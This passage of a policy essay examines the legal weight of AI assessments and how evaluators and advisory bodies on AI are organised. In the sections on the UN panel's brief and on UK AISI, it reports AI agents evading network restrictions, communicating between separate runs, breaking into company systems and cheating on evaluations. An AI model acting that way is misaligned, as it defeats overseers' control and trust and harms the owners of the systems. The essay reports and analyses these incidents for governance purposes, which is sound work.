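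Tobacco companies had less success against a finding that was influential but had no such consequences. In 1993 the EPA published a risk assessment that classified second-hand smoke as a known human carcinogen, which strengthened the case for banning smoking indoors. The industry persuaded a district judge to annul parts of it. An appeals court reversed him in *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative v. EPA* (2002), because the report influenced people only by persuasion and the law under which the EPA wrote it gave the agency no power to regulate. The judges feared that if they allowed this challenge, almost any government publication could end up in court.

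*Flue-Cured* may be the closest US precedent for a published AI test result. In the version of the invented test without an authority, an insurer and two banks dropped the company after reading "6 of 10". If the institute were a US agency, the company would probably have no case against it under *Flue-Cured*, even if the testers had miscounted. That is hard on the company, but the opposite rule would let any company that could afford a long lawsuit delay an unfavourable finding for years, as the tobacco case itself took nine.

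### Guidance that works like a rule

A US agency that wants to make a binding rule normally has to publish a draft and consider public comments. It can post guidance on its website without doing either. The D.C. Circuit's *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000) concerned 19 pages of EPA guidance on how often factories and power stations should measure their emissions. The judges read a 1992 rule as requiring state authorities to add regular monitoring to a plant's permit only if the existing standards had none. In the guidance, the EPA told the states to review nearly all the standards and to require more monitoring wherever they found it inadequate. A plant that had to test a smokestack once a year might now have to test it monthly, and the companies said a single test cost tens of thousands of dollars.

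The EPA argued that the guidance was not binding, citing a disclaimer in its last paragraph. The judges called this boilerplate, since the agency had put the same paragraph in all its guidance since 1991. They held that a document is binding in practice if, for example, an agency treats it as controlling in the field, bases enforcement on it, or leads companies to believe that it will reject permits that don't comply. The EPA could block state permits and admitted that its position was settled, and almost every state had complied. The agency could revise the guidance later, but that didn't make it any less binding, because legislatures can revise statutes too. The court set the guidance aside because the EPA had in effect amended its own rule without following the required procedure.

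Later rulings by the same court make it harder to challenge guidance on the grounds of its practical influence alone. In *Center for Auto Safety v. NHTSA* (2006), carmakers were following an agency's guidelines on regional recalls, but the court held that this compliance did not give the guidelines legal consequences. In *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (2014), the court gave most weight to whether states and mining companies could legally ignore the guidance, and found that they could. An output can therefore be binding in practice and still not be open to challenge in a US court. A challenger has a better chance if officials use the document against those who don't follow it.

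Hylas (2017), in *Final Agency Action in the Administrative Procedure Act*, criticises the *Bennett* test because its requirement of legal consequences seems to prevent courts from reviewing non-binding guidance before an agency enforces it. A company that thinks the guidance is unlawful has to comply or risk a penalty to find out whether a court agrees.

### Recommendations in EU law

The EU's treaties give an act's label more importance. Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes regulations, directives and decisions binding, but not recommendations and opinions. Article 263, which lets companies ask the EU courts to annul an act, excludes recommendations and opinions. An institution could try to avoid review by calling an order a recommendation, so judges also examine the content. The European Court of Justice wrote in *Salvatore Grimaldi v Fonds des maladies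 professionnelles* (1989) that the "choice of form cannot alter the nature of a measure".

Belgium's fund for occupational diseases refused to compensate Salvatore Grimaldi for a hand condition that was not on the national list. Grimaldi relied on European Commission recommendations from the 1960s, which urged member states to adopt a common European list. The European Court of Justice found that the recommendations were not intended to be binding, so Grimaldi could not claim any rights under them. But it also held that national courts must consider recommendations, especially when they help interpret national law or supplement binding EU rules. A Belgian judge therefore could not award compensation based on the recommendations alone, but could use them to choose between two readings of a Belgian law.

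Guidelines from the European Banking Authority (EBA) are a harder case because they put more pressure on recipients. National supervisors and banks must "make every effort to comply", and a supervisor that does not intend to comply has two months to say so and give its reasons. In 2017 the French supervisor said it complied with EBA guidelines on how banks design and sell products to consumers. The French Banking Federation objected that the EBA had no power to issue them. The European Court of Justice ruled in *Fédération bancaire française (FBF) v Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution* (2021) that the guidelines were not binding. Their wording was mostly non-mandatory, supervisors could depart from them by giving reasons, and the legislature had given the EBA only a power "to exhort and to persuade". In EU law, a duty to comply or explain does not by itself make a recommendation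 binding.

The federation could not have the guidelines annulled, but it got a ruling on whether they were lawful. Under Article 267, a national court can ask the Court of Justice whether an EU act is valid, even if the act is not binding. The judges said they had to review the guidelines strictly, because an agency that could issue guidelines on anything it liked might undermine the division of powers between the EU's institutions. They then upheld the guidelines. The EBA (2021) welcomed the judgment and stressed that supervisors and banks must still make every effort to comply. This route depends on a national court's willingness to ask, and when the federation later brought another case against EBA guidelines, France's highest administrative court did not refer it, according to Quelhas in *The hazards of ESAs guidelines judicial review*.

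Michal Bobek, then an advocate general advising the Court of Justice, argued for a broader right to sue. In a case about a Commission recommendation on online gambling, he proposed that people should be able to seek annulment of a recommendation that would lead a reasonable addressee to change its behaviour. The court declined to adopt his proposal in 2018. France had already broadened the right to sue. Since the *Fairvesta* case of 2016, its highest administrative court has heard challenges to regulators' non-binding statements if they could have notable economic effects or aim to change behaviour significantly. *Fairvesta* concerned press releases in which the financial markets regulator warned savers about certain property investments. A company could probably challenge a French regulator's public warning about an AI model on the same grounds, but it could not challenge a similar warning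 in the United States.

### When an authority overrules its experts

Courts also hear the opposite complaint, that an authority gave expert advice too little weight. Farmers used to feed animals the antibiotic virginiamycin to make them grow faster. Denmark banned this in 1998 because it feared that resistant bacteria would spread to people. The EU's scientific committee for animal nutrition examined the Danish evidence and saw no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. That December the Council, made up of member state ministers, still banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics across the EU. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, challenged the ban in court.

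Pfizer lost in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). The Court of First Instance, then the EU's lower court, held that the committee's opinion did not bind the institutions. It reasoned that members of such a committee have scientific legitimacy but no democratic legitimacy or political responsibility, and that scientific legitimacy alone does not justify exercising public authority. The Commission, which had proposed the ban, answers to the European Parliament. The court also treated how much risk society should accept as a political choice for the institutions to make after scientists had assessed the risk.

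The institutions still had to say why they disagreed with the committee, and their reasons had to be at least as scientifically rigorous as its opinion. They could meet this standard with a further opinion from the committee or with other evidence of comparable weight. In this case they relied partly on the committee's findings and partly on reports from other national and international bodies, and drew a more cautious conclusion.

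The standard is more demanding than an ordinary duty to comply or explain, which an authority might satisfy by saying that a recommendation costs too much. In the invented test, an EU authority could accept the result of 6 in 10 but make a policy choice not to order a delay because users would lose too much. If it rejected the result because it thought the practice network was unrealistic, *Pfizer* suggests that it would need technical evidence as good as the institute's. A separate authority therefore needs access to its own testers, which makes separation more expensive.

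In *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), decided on the same day, the court upheld the ban on another of the antibiotics, although the institutions had not obtained an up-to-date committee opinion on it. The court held that institutions may act without such an opinion only in exceptional circumstances and with other adequate guarantees of scientific objectivity. Judges also may not treat a committee's opinion as binding without explanation. In 2005 the European Court of Justice faulted the lower court for holding the EU liable over the Commission's delay in setting residue limits for the hormone progesterone. The lower court had relied on a committee's favourable opinion without explaining why the Commission had to follow it when other sources disagreed.

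### Voluntary food standards in trade law

A treaty can give legal weight to voluntary standards. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which two UN agencies set up in the early 1960s, publishes food standards, for example on pesticide residues, that governments may adopt or ignore. The World Trade Organization's SPS Agreement, which covers food safety and animal and plant health, came into force in 1995. It requires members to base their food safety measures on international standards where these exist, and designates the Codex standards for this purpose. A measure that conforms to Codex is presumed lawful. A country may choose stricter protection, but must support it with a risk assessment.

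Votes in Codex therefore began to matter in trade disputes. In July 1995 its members adopted standards for growth hormones in cattle by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions. The EU had banned meat from cattle treated with such hormones, and the United States and Canada brought complaints. The panel that first heard the dispute held that a measure is "based on" a standard only if it conforms to that standard. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body rejected that reading, partly because it would have turned voluntary standards into obligations. It also held that departing from a Codex standard does not by itself put the burden of proof on a country. The EU still lost because it had not based its ban on an adequate risk assessment, and in 1999 the WTO authorised the United States to retaliate against $116.8 million of European trade a year.

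Under the EU's AI Act, companies may choose whether to follow a harmonised European standard, but a company that does is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The people who write the standard therefore have some influence over what the law requires in practice, even if they have no power to give orders.

### Four AI outputs

The UN scientific panel's report does not bind anyone. Its mandate rules out prescriptions, and the General Assembly, which created it, can only make recommendations to states on such matters. Courts could still use the report as evidence. In *Urgenda* (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that the Netherlands cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by 2020. The duty to act came from human rights law, and the judges relied heavily on reports from the UN's climate panel to decide the size of the cut. A finding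 about AI could have a similar effect if a law already imposed a duty to prevent the harm in question.

No statute gives legal consequences to a test result from UK AISI, so by US standards the result resembles the EPA's report on second-hand smoke. English courts pay more attention to practical power. The Takeover Panel policed company takeovers without any legal powers of its own. In *Datafin* (1987), the Court of Appeal held that it could still review the Panel's decisions, because the Panel performed a public function and had great practical power. A court might therefore review a test result if ministers began to treat a pass as a condition of release. If Parliament made a pass a legal condition, the result would work much like the biological opinion in *Bennett*.

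Under the AI Act, the Commission "may" use its powers to investigate when the EU's Scientific Panel issues an alert about a model, but it does not have to. A provider probably can't have the alert annulled, since EU courts normally review preparatory steps only as part of a challenge to the final decision. If the Commission then decides against the panel's scientific findings, it will probably have to meet the standard in *Pfizer*. If it does nothing, there may be no decision to challenge.

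The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI explain which models the Act's rules cover, partly by setting an indicative threshold for the computing power used in training. The Commission calls the guidelines non-binding but says it will base its enforcement on them, which the D.C. Circuit treated as one sign that guidance is binding. Under *FBF*, an EU court would probably still class them as non-binding on companies. They restrict the Commission more, because the Court of Justice held in *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about guidelines on fines, that the Commission could not depart from its published guidelines without reasons compatible with equal treatment. The Commission alone enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, so a provider would probably contest the guidelines by challenging a fine in the EU courts, rather than through a national court as the French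 banks did.

In the table, "settled" means a legal text or established rule answers the question directly, and "inference" means the answer extends a ruling from another field to AI.

| Output | Does it bind anyone? | What indirect legal effect could it have? | Could a company challenge it in court? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel report | No (settled) | Evidence of what an existing legal duty requires (inference from *Urgenda*) | No court can annul it (settled) |
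| UK AISI test result | No (settled) | A condition of release, if ministers or Parliament made it one (inference from *Bennett* and *Datafin*) | Probably not, unless release depends on it (inference from *Datafin*) |
| EU Scientific Panel alert | No, the Commission may act but need not (settled) | The Commission needs scientific reasons to reject the panel's findings (inference from *Pfizer*) | Probably only together with a later decision (inference) |
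| Commission guidelines on general-purpose AI | Not companies (inference from *FBF*) | The Commission needs good reasons to depart from them (inference from *Dansk Rørindustri*) | Probably only by challenging a decision that applies them (inference) |

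## Bodies that produce evidence about AI

A company that dislikes a test result or a scientific report can rarely get a court to cancel it, so the quality of the evidence depends mainly on how the body that produces it is organised. People can influence a finding without falsifying it. In the invented test, a minister could tell the institute to look only at biological risks, so nobody would run the cyberattack. The company could lend the institute a version of the model with extra filters, or lend the model for only two days. Whoever funds the institute could cut its budget after an awkward result. An official who approves the text could move "6 of 10" from the summary to an appendix, and one who controls publication could delay the report until the model has been on sale for a month.

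The main bodies that produce evidence about AI divide these powers differently. The table includes the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) for comparison.

| Body | Who sets the questions | Who supplies the data or the model | Who pays | Who has the last word on the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | The General Assembly sets the scope and the panel picks topics | Published research and company disclosures | Governments and a foundation | The panel |
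| IPCC | Governments, with scientists | Published research | Governments | Authors for the chapters, governments and authors for the summary |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments set the scope, the chair and writers the content | Published research | The UK government supplies the secretariat | The chair |
| UK AISI | The institute, within the government's priorities | AI companies, voluntarily | The UK government | The institute and its department |
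| Private evaluator hired by a developer | Both, by contract | The developer | The developer | Depends on the contract |

### The UN panel on paper

Resolution 79/325 of the UN General Assembly created both the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue. The panel synthesises existing research and doesn't test models. It produces one "non-prescriptive" report a year and can add thematic briefs when it thinks they are necessary.

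The Secretary-General held an open call and recommended 40 people, whom the Assembly appointed for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when nominated, and members must continue to disclose them. The resolution includes a request that donors' contributions be made public, but no provision for publishing members' disclosures.

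Those disclosures matter because four of the 40 members have their main job at a large US technology company, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Tony Oweke, who wrote it, used to represent a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. Excluding company researchers would deprive the panel of expertise, since much of the work on frontier models happens inside companies. The four cannot outvote the other 36 members, but one person can do a lot to shape a chapter. Readers would need the disclosures and a record of who drafted what to judge that influence.

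The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Two Americans still sit on it, because members do not represent their governments. The US government can't block a report, but it could make the panel's work harder, since American companies hold much of the information the panel needs.

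Other governments have given up control over the text but kept some control over the panel's future. The Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms in the session that begins in September 2027, before the first members' terms end. The panel also needs donors. The first were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation.

Oweke writes that during the negotiations, governments wanted the panel's secretariat to draw on several UN agencies rather than be run by the UN's digital technology office, because UN agencies compete for money and mandates in this field. The head of that office has nonetheless coordinated the secretariat, with staff from other agencies. The panel says that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work and that the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on substance.

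### What the IPCC gains from government approval

Governments have much more say over the IPCC. They help define its questions, review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, the part that officials are most likely to read. Delegates have to agree on every line of the summary, although the scientists can refuse wording that contradicts the underlying chapters. In Berlin in 2014, delegates could not agree on graphs that grouped countries' emissions by income, and the summary came out without them. The graphs stayed in the full report, so the disagreement changed what most readers saw but not the underlying science.

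In return, a government that has approved a sentence will find it awkward to dispute it in climate negotiations. The AI panel's reports lack this advantage, because a government that dislikes one can say it never agreed to the text. Developing countries had wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel's administration and more say in nominating experts. Rich countries opposed any channel for government influence, as the Council on Foreign Relations recounts.

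The best argument for leaving governments out is speed. An IPCC assessment cycle takes six or seven years. The AI panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would grow more than a thousandfold in six years. An assessment on the IPCC's timetable would therefore describe obsolete systems.

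The panel wrote its first report within about three months of its first meeting, so outsiders had less time to find mistakes than they would have had at the IPCC. Thematic briefs also receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The resolution left open who would write the panel's rules of procedure. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member states decides the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. An expert body can write good rules for itself, but outsiders have more reason to trust rules that its members can't change for their own convenience.

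### The July report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. According to the page that introduces the report, its central warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The members declared a "broad consensus" but did not expect everyone to endorse every point, so readers can learn of a disagreement only where the text mentions it.

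One sign that a statement is not prescriptive is that readers could accept it and still choose different policies without contradiction. Most of the July report meets this test. For example, the panel found only limited evidence about how well laws, standards and voluntary commitments on AI work in practice, and a government could respond by legislating, waiting or paying for research.

A few passages in its governance chapter separate evidence from advice less well. The panel wrote that a "balanced approach" would combine binding laws with voluntary measures. This is advice, and the panel's own finding that the evidence is thin does little to support it. The panel also wrote that "more sustained processes are needed" for dialogue between developers, governments and scientists, and called a platform based at the UN "one promising option". Because the UN supplies the panel's secretariat, a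 sceptical government could reasonably ask whether a panel housed elsewhere would have written the same sentence, though the members may well have reached that view without any prompting.

The panel also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act on AI with too little evidence or wait until it may be too late. It did not say which mistake is worse, but UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). This division of labour is sensible because the choice between acting too early and too late depends on values, and Guterres holds a political office. The drawback is that the public received the evidence and the advice from the same organisation at about the same time.

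The report's definition of AI also drew criticism. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares it with earlier ones. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defined AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives" and as "designed to operate" with varying autonomy. It dropped both phrases in 2023, and the EU's AI Act restored the second. The UN panel used neither, and described systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio argues that this wording hides the people who build AI and will steer policy away from holding them responsible.

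The effect is probably small for now, because the definition has no legal force and the panel elsewhere attributes harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions", in a passage Salvaggio quotes with approval. The definition would matter more if legislators copied it into a liability law. Salvaggio also sees the influence of Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, who has warned that AI could threaten human existence. That is harder to establish, because 40 people with varied views agreed on the text. But it is right in general that a panel barred from giving advice still makes choices like this one, since no experiment can show whether a definition should mention developers.

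### The brief on OpenAI and Hugging Face

In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. It concerned AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity. AI agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Between May and July, these agents got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate, and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human directed the individual steps, according to the brief.

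The panel relied on the two companies' disclosures, on wider research and on an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a contractor worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in all. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Pacifici, 2026) records their statement that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. This is reassuring about what the investigators saw, but they could not vouch for records they were not shown. Forty independent experts wrote the panel's brief, but some of its facts depended on access that OpenAI could have refused.

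The panel says it issued no recommendations. It presented practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for decision-makers. Its main finding was that stopping these agents doesn't show that humans will keep control of more capable ones. A government could accept this finding and still reject new rules as too expensive. The panel also declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when it might happen.

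The brief seems to have stayed within the panel's mandate, but the press release did not. The release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), quoted Qinghua Lu, a member, as saying that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". The UN's news service then reported that the panel itself had called for safeguards to change, in a story Global Issues ran as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). Members serve in a personal capacity and are entitled to opinions, but a quotation in the panel's press release looks like the panel's view. The panel would lose nothing by leaving its members' policy views out of its announcements.

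Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected to the panel's choice of topic and its framing. They argued that the system did what its developers had built it to do, and that agents will predictably take harmful shortcuts if a company gives them a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and barely enforces its rules. In their view, the panel made the incident look like a technical puzzle by treating it as misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. They would rather hold the company liable.

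The panel did address the company's conduct. In its press release, it called the neglect of basic cybersecurity practices the "immediate lesson", and its brief discussed liability, including how hard it can be to prove what caused a loss. The two explanations are also compatible, because poor security can let agents out even if their training gave them a reason to look for an exit. The complaint about topics is harder to answer. In July the panel had planned briefs on subjects such as the environment, child safety and whether governance measures work. Its first brief was instead about loss of control, which put that risk in front of world leaders meeting in New York that week. The incident was new and serious enough to justify the change, but a rule against recommendations cannot limit the influence that comes from choosing topics. Published criteria for that choice would help.

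### The International AI Safety Report

Governments already had a scientific assessment of AI when the UN created its panel. Countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which covers general-purpose AI and which Bengio also chairs. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD may each nominate someone to a panel that advises the chair on the content. In an update before the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write that these nominees gave "technical feedback only" and that neither they nor the report endorse "any particular policy or regulatory approach".

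This arrangement lies between those of the IPCC and the UN panel. Governments can comment through their nominees, who are expected to promote the findings at home, but cannot veto a sentence. The rule on recommendations is also a little clearer than the UN's "non-prescriptive", because an editor can check a draft for endorsements. The UN panel's sentence about a balanced approach would probably have failed that check. Giving governments a voice did not secure American support. Time magazine reported in February 2026 that the United States had declined to back the new edition after supporting the previous one.

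The two reports have the same chair, and the UN panel repeatedly cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, including as a source for the evidence dilemma. Because of this overlap, a minister who finds the same warning in both reports should not count it as two independent confirmations.

### UK AISI and voluntary access

UK AISI can produce evidence that neither panel can, because companies let it test models before release. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, published in 2023 under the institute's earlier name, explained that Britain would first learn what advanced AI could do, then use that knowledge to inform its regulation.

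The AI Security Institute publishes some of its findings. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, drew on two years of testing in areas such as cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and developers' safeguards on their models, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). In July 2026 the institute reported finding models cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. This affects the quality of its evidence, since a model that cheats on a test may look more capable than it is. The institute has also assessed a Chinese model, Kimi K3, jointly with CAISI, the US centre.

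The institute has published results that could embarrass it. Over four days in July, it ran 122 tests with agents based on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and recorded 19 unauthorised actions. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported that some agents reached real systems outside the test. The institute found no resulting real-world harm. It had designed the tests itself, so it had a reason to play down the failures.

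The AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside a government department, so its findings reach the government fairly directly. Its directors have also written straight to the prime minister, in the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which the prime minister's office published the next day. Being this close to ministers makes it more likely that someone reads a finding before a model's release, but it also means that the institute's funders have political reasons to prefer some results. For example, a government courting investment from AI companies might not welcome a damning report on one of them.

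The institute can also advise a developer on how to reduce a risk, but it can't require the developer to follow the advice, as Ritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. This may be the most useful part of the arrangement for the developer, because the developer learns about a weakness before an attacker does.

### Whether Britain should compel access

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued in July 2026 that goodwill was not enough and called for a dedicated regulator that could compel companies to provide models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when someone identifies a harm. It praised UK AISI's technical ability but warned that its work was disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

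Voluntary access may also weaken the evidence. Suppose UK AISI plans to publish a harsh report on a company whose next model it hopes to test. The company could respond by refusing access to that model and perhaps to later ones. The institute's staff therefore have a reason to soften the report, even though the company doesn't pay them and they have no power over it. There is no public sign that they have done this, but outsiders would find it hard to detect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November 2026 that the institute's access to unreleased models had been under threat.

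The main reason to keep the institute out of regulation is that companies may tell it less if it can punish them, just as pilots told the US aviation regulator less. A law can force a company to hand over a model, but it is much harder to force engineers to explain where they think the model is weak. Officials who could block a release would also have past decisions to defend. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) says the institute keeps Britain in touch with developments in the United States and China, but is in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. Changing its role could put the relationships behind that contact at risk.

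Britain's leverage is limited too, since most of the companies whose models it wants to test are American. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before offering its two most capable models to foreigners. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone until the department lifted the controls on 1 July, as the University of Surrey recounts. A British law could not have overridden those controls to give UK AISI access. The university's researchers recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other rather than rely on commercial contracts.

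These arguments are mostly about powers to punish and to block, which differ from a power to obtain models for testing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory access and the lack of a power to stop a model as separate gaps, and Parliament could fill one without the other. A legal right of access would remove the institute's reason to soften its reports, while leaving it with no release decisions to defend. Alternatively, the new regulator could hold the right and ask UK AISI to do the testing. Companies would then expect the regulator to see the results, and might become guarded again. Parliament could reduce that problem by barring the regulator from fining companies over flaws they disclosed voluntarily. A few companies would go unpunished for those flaws, but that seems acceptable if it brings the flaws to light.

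Parliament has not settled whether AI testing should be compulsory. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing but did not rule out legislation. The government tabled a clause on inspecting and testing AI systems in October, but in mid-November UK AISI still had no legal power to demand a model. Burnham has since indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, as Business Quarter reported in December.

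### Evaluators that developers choose and pay

Governments can't test everything, and developers also use private evaluators. The developer usually chooses and pays the evaluator and decides what it may see, much as bond issuers choose and pay credit rating agencies.

Suppose an evaluator earns £2 million a year from a developer and could keep the contract for another five years. A harsh report would raise its chance of losing the contract from 10% to 40%, an expected loss of £3 million. A lenient report would lose it £20 million of other business if exposed, but the evaluator puts the chance of exposure at only 5%, an expected loss of £1 million. The lenient report is therefore worth £2 million more to the evaluator. Nobody has to offer a bribe, and the staff may sincerely believe they are giving a valued client the benefit of the doubt.

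Refusing payment from AI companies doesn't make an evaluator fully independent of them. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but both METR and UK AISI depend on the companies for access.

A field experiment in India provides better evidence than any yet available on AI about what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Factories in the state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In a study published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues left one group of factories under this system. For another group, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other teams repeat some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit on particulates, but repeat measurements found that 59% did. Auditors under the new system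 were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the result does not show how much random assignment would achieve without repeat measurements. Measuring smoke is also easier than measuring what an AI model can do. If two AI evaluators disagree, each may have used a defensible method, which makes leniency harder to prove and probably more tempting.

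### A clearinghouse for auditors

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a similar reform for AI in the United States. It objects that AI safety claims rest on tests that developers run themselves or give to firms they choose. The objection overlooks testing by the British and American governments, though that also depends on the developers' consent.

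Under their plan, Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to oversee private auditing firms. It would accredit firms that met minimum standards, and developers who opted in would pay fees to fund the system. When a developer needed an audit, the clearinghouse would choose the auditor. In the example above, a harsh report would no longer cost the evaluator £3 million, because the developer could not take its business elsewhere.

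The most important part of the proposal is assigning auditors to companies. The United States already has a public board that registers and inspects the auditors of listed companies, but the companies still choose and pay them. Accreditation of that kind can exclude incompetent firms without giving competent ones a reason to be strict. Accreditation could also do harm if it came too early. The UN panel considers methods for evaluating AI badly underdeveloped, and a list of approved methods could discourage auditors from trying better ones.

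Garcia and Siegel Singh give a legal reason for relying on private auditors. They argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the expertise and independence of federal agencies, which makes it harder for an agency to be a neutral technical judge. But the clearinghouse would be a federal body too. A White House that disliked an auditor's findings could press the clearinghouse to withdraw the firm's accreditation or send it less work. Assigning audits at random and publishing the reasons for every withdrawal would offer some protection.

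The opt-in fee is a bigger weakness. A developer that expects a bad audit can stay out, and if several large developers left together, the clearinghouse would lose much of its income. It would then have a reason to keep developers happy, which is the problem it was meant to solve.

A legal requirement would prevent developers from opting out of audits, and Illinois has passed one. SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. Annual audits are better suited to checking whether a company follows its own safety procedures than to catching a dangerous model, which the company could release and replace between audits. And if developers choose and pay their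 auditors, the requirement will bring auditors more business without making them stricter. Illinois legislators have until 2028 to add a clearinghouse that assigns auditors to developers.

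## Bodies that advise on AI

An audit may show that a model is dangerous, but someone still has to work out what to do about it. Governments and AI companies have set up boards, forums and committees to recommend a course of action, but most of these bodies cannot make anyone follow their recommendations. If no one had held binding authority in the invented test, the company could have ignored the adviser's recommendation of a three-month delay and released the model the next day.

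### What makes advice hard to ignore

Advisers without legal power get most of their influence from a right to be consulted, publication, a duty on the recipient to respond, or the threat of resignation. A right to be consulted is most useful early on, because a company can easily change a release date it hasn't announced, but the company can still ignore the advice. If the advice is published, employees, insurers and journalists can ask why the company went ahead despite it. However, a company may be less candid with an adviser who will publish, which can make the advice worse.

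A duty to respond to advice makes the recipient give a reason, which others can then challenge. An official can satisfy a loosely worded duty with a sentence such as "we consider a delay disproportionate", so it helps to require a public answer that addresses the adviser's argument.

Advisers can also threaten to leave. In 2022 Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without first consulting its AI ethics board. Nine of the 11 members resigned publicly, as Schuett, Reuel and Carlier recount in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023). Axon paused the project around the same time, and later set up a new council that comments on a limited number of products. The members who left may have helped to stop the drones, but they had no say over what Axon built next. A threat to resign is therefore most useful before anyone carries it out, and it is weak if the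 company can easily find replacements.

### The three EU bodies

The EU's AI Act created three advisory bodies, which differ mainly in whom their members represent. Members of the AI Board represent governments. The board cannot overturn a national authority's decision, but the Commission has a practical reason to listen to the governments on it, because national authorities enforce most of the Act outside the rules on general-purpose models. Ireland chaired the board's tenth meeting, on 18 November 2026, because it held the EU's rotating presidency. The board then endorsed rules under which it will elect a chair for a two-year term, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. That should give the chair more time to finish work on a subject.

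Members of the Advisory Forum represent people with a stake in the rules. The Commission appointed 174 of them on 1 June 2026 from more than 700 applicants, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026). The membership has to balance commercial against non-commercial interests, and small firms against large ones. The Commission must consult the Forum when it requests a new technical standard or drafts common specifications, which can stand in for a missing standard. This right to be consulted is valuable because the Act gives harmonised standards legal weight. On other subjects, the Forum gives opinions when the Board or the Commission asks for them. It must also publish an annual report, where it could record that the Commission had ignored its advice.

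The Scientific Panel's 60 experts speak only for themselves. They cannot work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the Commission must publish the experts' declarations of interest. These rules are stricter than the UN panel's. The two panels share a member, Yoshua Bengio, so their warnings are not fully independent of each other.

The panel is less independent of the Commission than of the companies. The Commission chooses the panel's members, decides whether to renew their terms, and appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation. It also provides the secretariat, which has to agree to the panel's rules of procedure.

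| | AI Board | Advisory Forum | Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | One representative per member state | 174 stakeholders from business, civil society and academia | 60 independent experts |
| Who chooses them | National governments | The Commission | The Commission |
| Can it advise unasked? | Yes | Only in its annual report | Yes, by sending an alert |
| When the Commission must involve it | Before acting on an alert | When requesting standards or drafting common specifications | When it receives an alert, which it must assess |

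### How a qualified alert works

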